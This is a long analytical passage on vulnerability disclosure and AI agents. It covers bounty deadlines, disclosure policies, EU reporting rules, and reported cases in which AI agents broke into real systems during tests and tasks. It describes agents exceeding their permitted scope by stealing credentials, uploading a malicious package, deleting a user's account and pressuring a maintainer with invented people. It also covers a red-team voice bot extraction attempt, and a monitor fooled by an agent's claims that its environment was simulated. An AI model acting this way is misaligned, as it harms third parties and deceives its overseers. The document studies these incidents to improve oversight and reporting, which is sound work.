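Project Zero also tells the public that a flaw exists before it explains the flaw. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team names the owner, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Companies that build on the product then know a repair is due.

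### Installed software and online services

The delay before publication mainly protects people who have to install a fix themselves. When the owner of an online service such as Lilli fixes the one copy that everyone uses, the fix protects every user at once. After that, publishing the details puts few people at risk unless another service has the same flaw.

OpenAI generally assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its servers. The finder's blog post can therefore be the only detailed public account of a server flaw.

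If the owner of a service doesn't respond to a report, users can't fix the flaw themselves. CERT/CC tried to coordinate with Retell AI, which sells AI voice agents, and then published the weakness in the company's service anyway. It could only advise people not to give sensitive information to voice agents, and developers to limit what their agents can do.

Testing an online service is also riskier. A finder can attack their own copy of FFmpeg without affecting anyone else, but the only copy of Lilli held McKinsey's data. Most of the arguments about permission and restraint therefore concern online services.

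### Does a disclosure policy authorise an agent?

A few days after the McKinsey break-in began, CodeWall reported flaws in Jack & Jill, a London recruitment start-up whose AI voice bots talk to job seekers and employers. Price confirmed in *Hacking Jack & Jill*, an interview published by Sowash, that he had not contacted the company before the test. He said many companies have disclosure policies that "kind of invite ethical hackers to probe their systems". When a host suggested this gave him an unofficial invitation, he agreed.

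Price has a point, because a promise not to sue anyone who follows a policy's rules is meant for strangers, and it would be useless if each of them had to negotiate a contract first. If the rules allow automated tools, there is no obvious reason why a person must type each command. The policy can therefore authorise an agent in the same way as any other tool its operator uses.

But a policy authorises only what its owner has agreed to. Under CISA's template for US government agencies, the agency treats research as authorised if the researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy, but only for systems and services it has expressly listed. OpenAI directs researchers to a policy that explains how to request authorisation and which tests are in scope. Some policies also ban automated scanning or heavy traffic. A page that only gives an email address for reporting flaws does not give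 permission to look for them.

Price spoke of "a lot of these companies" but did not identify a policy published by Jack & Jill, and CodeWall's post doesn't mention one either. If Jack & Jill had not published one, he had no written permission. A grateful reply may make a lawsuit unlikely, but it doesn't mean the owner agreed to the test beforehand.

In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith, avoid harm, and use the results primarily to improve security. Price told Sowash that the test was part of CodeWall's "marketing efforts", which may conflict with the word "solely". But most security firms publish research partly to attract customers, and a strict reading would exclude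 much of the industry, so prosecutors would probably give more weight to what the agent did. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent the system's owner from suing.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour under which a company promises to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised. This could protect someone who tries to trick a company's voice bot, but it doesn't settle what an AI agent may do to an ordinary database.

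British researchers have less protection. Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990 without a defence for security research, so unauthorised access can be a crime even if a researcher reports everything and takes nothing. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards. Until Parliament changes the law, researchers in Britain depend on the owner's permission.

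Anthropic's policy for its own research, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, has the stricter scope. It covers flaws in open-source software, and in closed-source software only where Anthropic has obtained authorisation.

### Proving a flaw without taking anything

Researchers who test someone else's system are supposed to show that the flaw exists and then stop. Under CISA's template, they may use an exploit only as far as they need to confirm the flaw, and may not take data or move on to other systems. If they come across sensitive data, they must stop and tell the agency immediately.

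Suppose a tester suspects that a flaw in the garden shop's website exposes customers' records. The tester can open an account, order a trowel, and use the flaw to fetch that order without signing in. This shows that the flaw exposes customer records, and the tester has read only their own. To check whether an intruder could also change prices, the tester can look up the account's permissions in the database without changing any prices.

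CodeWall's agent did something similar at Jack & Jill. According to CodeWall's *AI vs AI*, it combined four flaws:

- A tool for improving CVs fetched any secure web address a visitor entered, including internal ones, and so revealed the settings of the sign-in system.
- Those settings showed that a test mode was still on, which let anyone sign in with a fixed code and an email address at any company.
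- The service matched new users to a company by the domain of their email address, without checking that they belonged there.
- It then granted administrator rights to any user who was signed in, even one who had come through the job seekers' entrance.

The agent used an address at CodeWall's own domain and joined CodeWall's existing account, which had three users. As an administrator, it could read CodeWall's contract and staff list and edit its job advertisements. This is close to ideal minimal proof because, without opening another client's account, the agent showed that the same method would almost certainly have worked on any other client.

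Price's interview with Sowash is less reassuring, because he said the flaws "allowed us to get access to other organizations recruitment data", including applicants' conversations with the bot. He may have meant only that the agent could have read such data. If it did read the data, it went well beyond what the proof required. CodeWall's post shows access only to its own account, and The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump* found no independent verification of any of the claims.

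The agent also found that Jack, the voice bot for job seekers, issued connection credentials to anyone who asked. CodeWall says that with "zero prompting" the agent generated synthetic speech, joined a session and held 28 exchanges with Jack. The agent posed as a job seeker and a journalist, then tried to extract the bot's instructions, which Jack refused to reveal.

The order of events is unclear. CodeWall's story and The Decoder's report place the conversations after the takeover, but in CodeWall's timeline the voice findings date from 1 March, and CodeWall did not confirm the takeover until 5 March. The agent may therefore have talked to Jack before anyone had established how serious the other flaws were.

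In either order, the agent had proved the voice flaw as soon as it joined a session without credentials. The 28 exchanges tested whether Jack would give away secrets. An owner might well want to know that, but testing it needs separate permission. In one exchange, the agent claimed to be Donald Trump, said he had bought the company, and ordered Jack to hand over all its candidate data. If Jack had obeyed, the agent would have received strangers' personal information, so the test could succeed only by breaking the rule against taking data. In a safer test, the agent would have posed as one of two invented candidates and asked Jack for the other's details.

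CodeWall also waited until 5 March to tell the company's chief executive about several flaws it had documented by 1 March, including the one in the CV tool. The company issued a fix within an hour. The delay gave other intruders four unnecessary days to exploit the flaws. A finder who hopes to combine small flaws into a dramatic one has a reason to wait, because an early report may lead the owner to fix a flaw that the agent still needs.

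### Who should set the stopping rule?

Price said CodeWall gives its agent a two-hour window, and after the first findings "we kept digging". A time limit doesn't restrict what an agent does during that time. CodeWall cites the lack of prompting as evidence of the agent's initiative, but it also suggests that nobody at CodeWall had told the agent to stop once it had proved a flaw.

The system's owner should set the limits of the test in a published policy or a contract, because its systems and its customers' data are at risk. Within those limits, the operator should write the stopping rule before the test starts and be accountable for it afterwards. The agent should not decide when to stop, because it has a goal to pursue and has no reputation to lose and cannot be jailed. Agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but most continued.

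Operators should therefore build as much of the rule as possible into the harness instead of relying on an instruction. The harness can block connections to systems that aren't on a list, block commands that change data, and cap the number of records a query returns. It can also pause the agent when it reports a flaw, so that a person can decide whether any further step is necessary. These controls will miss some violations, so someone still has to read what the agent proposes to run. For example, a cap on results wouldn't catch a program that searches every customer record but returns only the line "no match".

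### What it costs to check a report

Owners have to read the reports, and agents can write them faster than people can check them. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, ended his bounty, a payment for each valid report. He had received seven submissions in 16 hours that month, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*. He had already tried to discourage careless reports in several ways. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. He also banned users, but they could open new accounts the next day, and shaming people in public helped only somewhat.

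Stenberg had said that fewer than 5% of reports in 2025 were valid. If 5% are valid, the project has to read 20 reports on average to find one real flaw. At two hours each, that takes 40 hours before anyone starts on the repair.

In April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se) that worthless reports were no longer a problem. The share of valid reports had recovered to 15 or 16%, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. At 15.5%, maintainers spend about 13 hours checking reports for each real flaw they find, compared with 40 hours at 5%. But the total work would still grow for a project that received 200 reports one year at 5% and 400 the next at 15.5%. Its checking time would double from 400 hours to 800, and the number of real flaws to repair would rise from 10 to 62.

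It's hard to tell why curl's reports improved. Curl stopped paying for reports, which removed a reason to send rubbish, and changed how it accepted them, but the models also got better over the same months. Other programmes still struggled later in the year. *Policy Pulse* is a weekly briefing from disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbour for researchers. Its September issue, *Policy Pulse* (2026), cites a figure of 80% of reports being invalid, which would mean 10 hours of work for each real flaw. It recommends that owners require a working demonstration or a proposed fix with each report.

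GitHub already requires a working demonstration for its bounty programme, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). This shifts much of the work of proving a flaw to the sender. If checking a report takes 15 minutes with a demonstration instead of two hours, finding one real flaw takes five hours even when only 5% of reports are valid. The demonstration has to run on the owner's machine, because a model's own assurance is weak evidence. Mythos Preview labelled even its four false alarms about curl "confirmed", a word that Stenberg found "a little amusing" in a passage quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

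A valid report can also waste time if someone has already reported the same flaw. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that its bounty programme receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long. Duplicates still carry some information, because if several honest finders have found the same flaw, a dishonest one may have too.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic handle flaws in other people's software

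OpenAI and Anthropic both use their models to look for flaws in other people's software, so their disclosure policies affect how many reports maintainers receive and how long maintainers have to respond. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline. Anthropic's policy does, and on 16 November 2026 the company shortened the deadline for reports sent from 1 January 2027. Reports sent before 2027 keep the 90-day limit.

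| | OpenAI | Anthropic, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal time of publication | When the owner agrees | After 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others, or on repair if that is sooner |
| Extra time | No deadline to extend | 14 days if the owner is making progress |
| Attackers are using the flaw | May publish | 7 days, with 7 more if the owner asks |
| Owner doesn't respond | May publish or tell bodies such as CISA | Seeks an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline |
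| Human check | A security engineer reviews every report | A human researcher has "generally" confirmed the flaw |
| Large numbers of reports | No stated limit | Tries to agree a manageable pace first |

OpenAI's policy helps an overworked maintainer by allowing as much time as a repair needs. But if the owner always seems about to finish, users could go a year without being told about the flaw. OpenAI may publish if it judges that the owner has shown too little diligence. It also checks whether it uses the affected software itself, which gives it an early chance to protect its own systems.

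Anthropic has not always kept to its disclosure deadlines. In June VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. In November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that were already overdue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. VulnCheck also complained that the policy seemed to contradict itself about when details are published. In the new version, Anthropic still promises to share details at the deadline or when the flaw is repaired, whichever comes first, but also to wait 30 days after a repair before publishing "full technical details". It doesn't explain how the two differ.

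The promise of human review also has limits. Outside firms did not review most of the reports counted on Anthropic's dashboard, and Anthropic warns that those reports may include false positives. Some were sent unchecked because maintainers had asked for them that way. Anthropic's staff may have reviewed others, but the dashboard doesn't give a number.

Anthropic gives maintainers 30 days, but it asks for more patience from people who find flaws in its own products. Under its bounty rules, it asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it confirms in writing that they may. Anthropic usually needs less time than those maintainers, because it can repair an online service faster than a volunteer can get a repair to every user of a program. The difference is common in the industry, since bounty programmes pay people partly for their silence, but it lets Anthropic decide the timing both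 for flaws it finds and for flaws others find in its products.

Customers with access to a powerful model also need disclosure rules. Anthropic at first required its Project Glasswing partners to keep their findings within the programme. In May it let them share findings with outsiders, including maintainers and regulators, if they followed responsible-disclosure standards, according to Quartz (2026).

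### Should the deadline be shorter or longer?

The argument for shorter deadlines is that flaws no longer stay secret for long. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it expects attackers with similar tools to find many of the same ones. The Decoder reports that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw quiet for five days, but others who had found it independently broke the embargo within hours. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, treats any flaw found by AI as already public, according to Hackaday.

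AI also helps attackers after a patch is released, when they can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. The Decoder describes a test in which AI turned a patch into an exploit in 30 minutes, which used to take specialists days. Project Zero dropped its extra 30-day delay before publishing details because withholding them does little good if attackers can work out the flaw from the patch.

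The case for longer deadlines is that maintainers can't keep up. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that they will eventually "burn out and give up". By then, VulnCheck had counted 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that software companies told Project Zero a harsh deadline could make them fix its findings before more serious flaws, and that some might stop trying.

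Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had repaired every flaw her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except for one that took 31. This is good evidence that 30 days is feasible for a well-documented report from a respected team, but weaker evidence about the flood of reports as a whole. Only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported have been repaired, though many of those reports were recent. Large companies can be slow too. Google's own Android team took 71 days to repair flaws that Project Zero reported in November 2025, which would miss both of the coming deadlines.

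A shorter deadline protects users only if it makes owners work faster. Suppose an owner normally takes 60 days to repair a flaw, and in each week before the repair there is a 10% chance that attackers find it independently. The risk that they find it by day 60 is about 59%. If a 30-day deadline makes the owner finish by day 30, the risk falls to 36%. If the owner still takes 60 days, publication on day 30 reveals the flaw to every attacker, and the risk becomes 100%. With these numbers, the shorter deadline lowers the average risk only if at least 64% of owners speed up.

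If attackers had only a 1% chance of finding the flaw each week, about 96% of owners would have to speed up. The calculation leaves out how long attackers have to use the flaw and what defenders can do once they know about it. But it shows why the rate of rediscovery matters so much, and why Google's growing number of duplicates is better evidence for the shorter deadline than the total number of flaws is. Nobody has published a good estimate of how often attackers rediscover flaws.

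More help for maintainers would lessen the conflict. In June the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a shared response team for important open-source projects, with about 20 founding members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as *Policy Pulse* reported. A team that can check reports and write fixes makes a 30-day deadline easier to meet for a project with two volunteers.

### Reporting under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

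Some of these deadlines are now law in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to tell the authorities when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go through a shared platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users but doesn't have to publish the technical details.

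The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the owner's permission. A flaw that a researcher finds in good faith, with or without an agent, doesn't trigger it, so thousands of reports from Anthropic's models would create no duty to notify anyone until an attacker used one of the flaws. The act mainly covers products that companies sell, so an in-house chatbot like Lilli would normally fall outside it. It also exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so it doesn't apply to many of the volunteers who receive these reports.

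While lawmakers were negotiating the act, dozens of security experts objected that it would give governments a collection of unrepaired flaws, which spies could use and criminals would want to steal. The final text lets a national team delay passing a report to other countries' teams for good security reasons. It still requires the manufacturer to send the first warning within a day, which for many flaws will be weeks before a repair exists.

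## What should developers disclose when their own agents break in?

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's own agents used a security flaw to break into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about the flaw, which it called a "security vulnerability". The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public and looked like the first step in coordinated disclosure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on papers that the government gave parliament in November, reports that the agency's staff found the email almost 36 hours later. After the weekend they began checking whether the vulnerability was real.

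A developer whose agent has broken into a system has to tell the owner what the agent did, whereas an ordinary flaw report warns of what an intruder could do. The owner needs to know when the agent got in, which addresses and accounts it used, what it read, changed or left behind, and which passwords to replace. The owner also needs to know what the developer will do with its data, because the developer's transcripts probably contain a copy of whatever the agent read.

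The developer holds most of this information and may be the only party that knows about the break-in. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that Services Australia might not have discovered the break-in without the email. A developer also has less to gain from speaking up than an outside finder, since the finder gets credit and sometimes a bounty, while the developer gets bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit.

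### What Anthropic's review covered

Anthropic began searching for break-ins by its own models on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents across six of these runs, about one in every 23,500.

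All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break in and retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym. Irregular supplied the practice networks, and the two companies had misunderstood each other about internet access. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but the machines were online. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. In the sixth, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software.

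On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which happened in January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its practice target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the exercise didn't work. It then got into an outside organisation's machine, found a password in a file, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

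That run was not among the 141,006. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the transcripts worth scanning, and the agent missed a batch, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR. As far as anyone knows, the July review caught every break-in in the transcripts it examined, but because that set was incomplete, the July announcement covered only three of the four incidents now known.

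A company could test its scan by planting invented break-ins among the transcripts and counting how many the scan finds. That wouldn't reveal whether a batch of transcripts was missing from the scan. To check for that, an auditor would need a separate list of every test the company ran, perhaps from its billing records for computing time.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity", though there may have been less severe ones. Finding all four is encouraging, but a scan that catches only half of all break-ins would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also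 knew about all four before it ran the scan.

A model used to read the transcripts can be misled by the agent's written reasoning. Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors, also a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about half. The wider scan did recognise this incident, but a developer could guard against the problem by running each scan both with and without the agent's reasoning.

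### What happened to other people's systems

In its July announcement, Anthropic counted three organisations whose systems its models had entered. That count gives readers little information about what the models did in those systems or to anyone else.

Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account to publish its package. The account required an email address, which required a phone number. Mythos 5 tried and failed to buy a number with other people's payment credentials and with cryptocurrency, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. Code hidden in the package sent out the company's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into one of its databases.

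The security company therefore had its system accessed and its data exfiltrated, though Mythos 5 had not known the company existed. Anthropic's July post does not identify the owners of the other 14 systems. If each had a different owner, the package ran on computers belonging to 15 organisations, but the count of three includes only one of them.

The description of the Opus 4.7 incident changed between July and September. In July, Anthropic wrote that the four runs had extracted credentials and "obtained access to" a database with several hundred rows of production data. A reader could take that to mean the rows were merely reachable. The September description details the most aggressive of the four runs, in which the model downloaded the email addresses of all the company's users (it counted 433), copied users' chat histories and deleted a user's account. The July post doesn't mention the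 deletion, which affected someone outside the test.

### How the explanation changed

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. Anthropic argued that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew this account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

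Anthropic had meanwhile rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes changing the information they received. In July it had been cautiously encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it identified its target as real. In reruns from the same point, that model stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. Mythos 5 continued much as before when given clearer evidence that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

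The results for Opus 4.7 are the most useful to anyone else who runs such tests.

| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

These figures include runs in which the model only read pages or data. More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but an explicit prohibition from the operator stopped the attack. None of Claude's prompts in the four incidents specified which systems were off limits.

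The September account is more believable than the July one because it reflects worse on Anthropic. In it, Anthropic also admits that it was a mistake to leave some alignment training out of Mythos 5, a decision it made partly because staff found the resulting version more usable. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, so these findings may change again.

### One cause, several break-ins

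Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had been involved in a similar incident, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August. The model had exploited a real website whose name matched a fictional target's, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Martin reports that Meta confirmed its own case the same week. ComplexDiscovery reports that an Irregular spokesperson traced Meta's case to the issue Anthropic had already described.

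Later in August, Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which attributes the problem to one scenario. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company database. Irregular's engineers had chosen a company name they believed nobody used. Irregular argues that because its clients' disclosures share this origin, they are "not materially separate incidents".

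Irregular writes that different models attacked the same real domain. Consistent with that, Opus 4.7 found during its attack that the company's system already contained users with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Several developers' models may therefore have broken into the same company because of its name.

In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to how Irregular counted incidents. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he said. If Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Meta's models all attacked the same company, it had at least six intrusions to investigate, four of them by Opus 4.7, though an engineer repairing the test network may reasonably see one problem. The single scenario also doesn't cover everything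 that happened in Irregular's environments. According to Anthropic, its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and the fourth came from another challenge.

Irregular puts the rate of incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations but doesn't say how many simulations it ran. There would have been fewer than ten incidents if it ran 100,000, but there could have been almost a hundred if it ran a million. Woodward complained that an outside reader could not falsify anything in the post, because it gives no dates, doesn't name anyone responsible for the repairs and has no criteria for judging whether the repairs worked. He also criticised how prominently the post said that Irregular had no evidence that its customers' systems were breached. Its customers are the AI developers, not the companies their models attacked.

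Some of this criticism goes too far. Irregular does say that the affected third parties were notified, though it gives no dates, while The Record reports that it didn't say whether they had been. Irregular also explains why monitoring is hard. The log of a hacking test is full of attacks, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything, and the break-ins usually came hundreds of turns into a run. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec replied that Irregular should have solved this problem before it sold the tests.

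### A fuller disclosure from a government tester

AISI published a more useful account on 4 August, though it too had lost control of a test. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect and that only human vigilance had stopped others. One agent also left notes and accounts in public for other agents to use. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a GitHub access token that the other company's agent had left behind.

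AISI gave the dates of the activity and explained how it noticed. Its security team saw data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, on 28 July, and stopped the runs within an hour. AISI also accepted part of the blame because it had deliberately given the agents internet access, had not told them to avoid attacking people with it, and had set up some runs so badly that the agent thought no permitted solution existed.

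These conditions explain why one in 12 AISI runs went wrong, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's July review. Neither figure is Claude's overall rate of breaking into systems. A developer that publishes a rate needs to state which runs are in the total, whether the agents could reach the internet, and whether the task had a solution.

AISI could be candid more easily than a developer could, because it had no product to protect and most of the bad behaviour came from another organisation's model. It also discovered the activity within three days, so the records were recent.

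### The Medicare portal

AISI wrote in August that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing scenarios. By then, an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare website. OpenAI had given the agent a question about medical spending, and nobody had asked it to hack anything. According to Information Age's timeline, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then attacked the Medicare portal before dawn on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States).

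OpenAI said in its email that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model read some of the portal's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model read patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor".

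That seems a fair description of what this agent did, if OpenAI's account is complete. The flaw was more serious than the harm, because an intruder who can run instructions on a server can do much more than read health statistics. The flaw also remained for other intruders to find. The government began its own forensic investigation, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it would examine why government systems had not detected the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

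On 4 August, OpenAI promised clearer processes for notifying people about incidents. Its security team had documented this incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs, but the company took at least 29 more days to tell Services Australia. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. But the facts in the email fit into a few sentences, and Services Australia needed only the one about the open flaw to start protecting its server.

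The government also lost time, as the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator didn't learn of the break-in until nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI contributed to the delay by using the channel for reporting flaws, where staff first check whether a stranger's claim is true. Developers should report an intrusion directly to the target's security chief and, if the target is a public agency, also to the national cyber authority.

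The number of affected websites also rose. On 24 September ministers mentioned three other sites that the agents might have contacted, and Marles said those contacts seemed entirely normal. By the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. It had also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things that nobody intended, though that count doesn't show how many suffered a break-in. Some of these organisations may run websites among the 55 from which OpenAI's agents had collected data, according to the forensics firm Asymmetric Security.

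The week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, using about 7,000 specialised processors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search goes back only to November 2025. It does include ordinary research tasks, like the one that led to the Medicare portal break-in. A search limited to hacking tests, as Anthropic's first one was, would have missed a break-in of that kind.

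### The dates compared

All dates are in 2026. "Discovery" is when the developer or tester found out, not the target.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Target told | Government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, but it already knew of the break-in | By OpenAI, unknown; Hugging Face contacted the FBI | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
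| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April; exact dates unknown | 24 July | 27 July for two; the third by 9 September | Unknown | 30 July |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August, day unknown | By 9 September, day unknown | Unknown | 9 September |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub by 4 August, day unknown | AISI is a government body | 4 August |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | Unknown | By 29 July | By 4 August, day unknown | Unknown | 4 August |
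| Meta model at Irregular | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Week ending 7 August |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June, US time | By 12 August | 10 September; staff read the email on 11 September | Prime minister's office about 19 September | 24 September |

The longest delays came before discovery. The fourth Anthropic incident, a January break-in, went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the first three went unnoticed for about three months. Once Anthropic had found the first three, it tried to tell the targets within three days and told the public within six. A reporting deadline would have shortened the Medicare delay by several weeks, but it would have done little about the January break-in, which Anthropic didn't discover until August.

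### What a reporting law would have to settle

The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a rule. Information Age reports that the government wants to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The cases in the table show that the rule's effect would depend heavily on its wording.

A law could give developers 72 hours to disclose a break-in, the same limit the GDPR sets for notifying a regulator. If the clock started when the developer discovered the break-in, Anthropic's notices of 27 July would have been roughly on time and OpenAI's notice to Services Australia would have been almost four weeks late. Under the GDPR, the clock starts when the organisation responsible for the data learns of the breach. By that rule, the deadline in the Medicare case would have been 14 September, and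 OpenAI's silence in August would not have counted towards the 72 hours.

Counting the disclosure deadline from the developer's discovery also has a weakness, because a developer that doesn't read its agents' transcripts may never discover a break-in. The law would also have to require regular searches of the transcripts, or count from the day a reasonably careful developer would have noticed.

A law would also need to apply to tests. In every case in the table, a developer or tester was running the agent for its own purposes, usually with some safeguards switched off. A law limited to harm from products in customers' hands would cover none of these cases. A law that required proof of a loss might not cover the Medicare case, unless the cost of the investigation counted as a loss.

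If only developers had to report, regulators might also miss what contractors know. Irregular, a contractor, knew that its environment had affected several developers, but each developer could see only its own runs, so no regulator would necessarily receive Irregular's total. The Record found that neither Irregular nor its clients had said publicly whether they had notified regulators.

### Telling people early or waiting

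Developers have good reasons to delay disclosure. If a developer warns a hundred organisations on thin evidence, some of their security teams will look for intruders who were never there. Publishing before the target has repaired the flaw helps other attackers. An early account can also mislead people for a long time, because many of its readers won't see the correction. Anthropic's reassuring explanation of its incidents, for example, went uncorrected for six weeks.

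Most of these reasons apply to publication, not to a private message. Services Australia could have taken its portal offline in August without knowing why the agent attacked it. A false alarm would have taken up some of the agency's staff time, whereas the delay left a real security hole open for another month. Kwon came to the same view, telling the inquiry that it was "better to inform even with partial information".

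Early publication also helped uncover other cases. Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. OpenAI didn't publish its full technical report on Hugging Face until 26 August. If OpenAI had said nothing until then, Anthropic would probably have started its review about five weeks later, and the companies its models had broken into would have found out that much later.

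The errors in Anthropic's July post suggest what an early account should leave out. Its dates and number of runs have held up. The errors were mainly in its explanation of what Claude had believed, which none of the targets needed that week. A first notice can give the number of targets (and their names, if they agree), the dates, the models, what the agents read, copied and changed, and which records the developer has searched so far. Claims about the agents' motives can wait until someone has tested them. It is especially valuable to state exactly what the search covered. Because Anthropic had published the number of runs (141,006) and how it chose them, it could later explain precisely why the fourth incident was missing.

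Corrections need to reach people who read the first version. The July post has a correction dated 3 August, but it concerns only the name of a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes changes to the company's practices. The deleted account and the withdrawn claims about Claude's beliefs appeared in another post in September. Anthropic could easily have put a dated list of changes at the top of the original page, with each old claim beside the new one.
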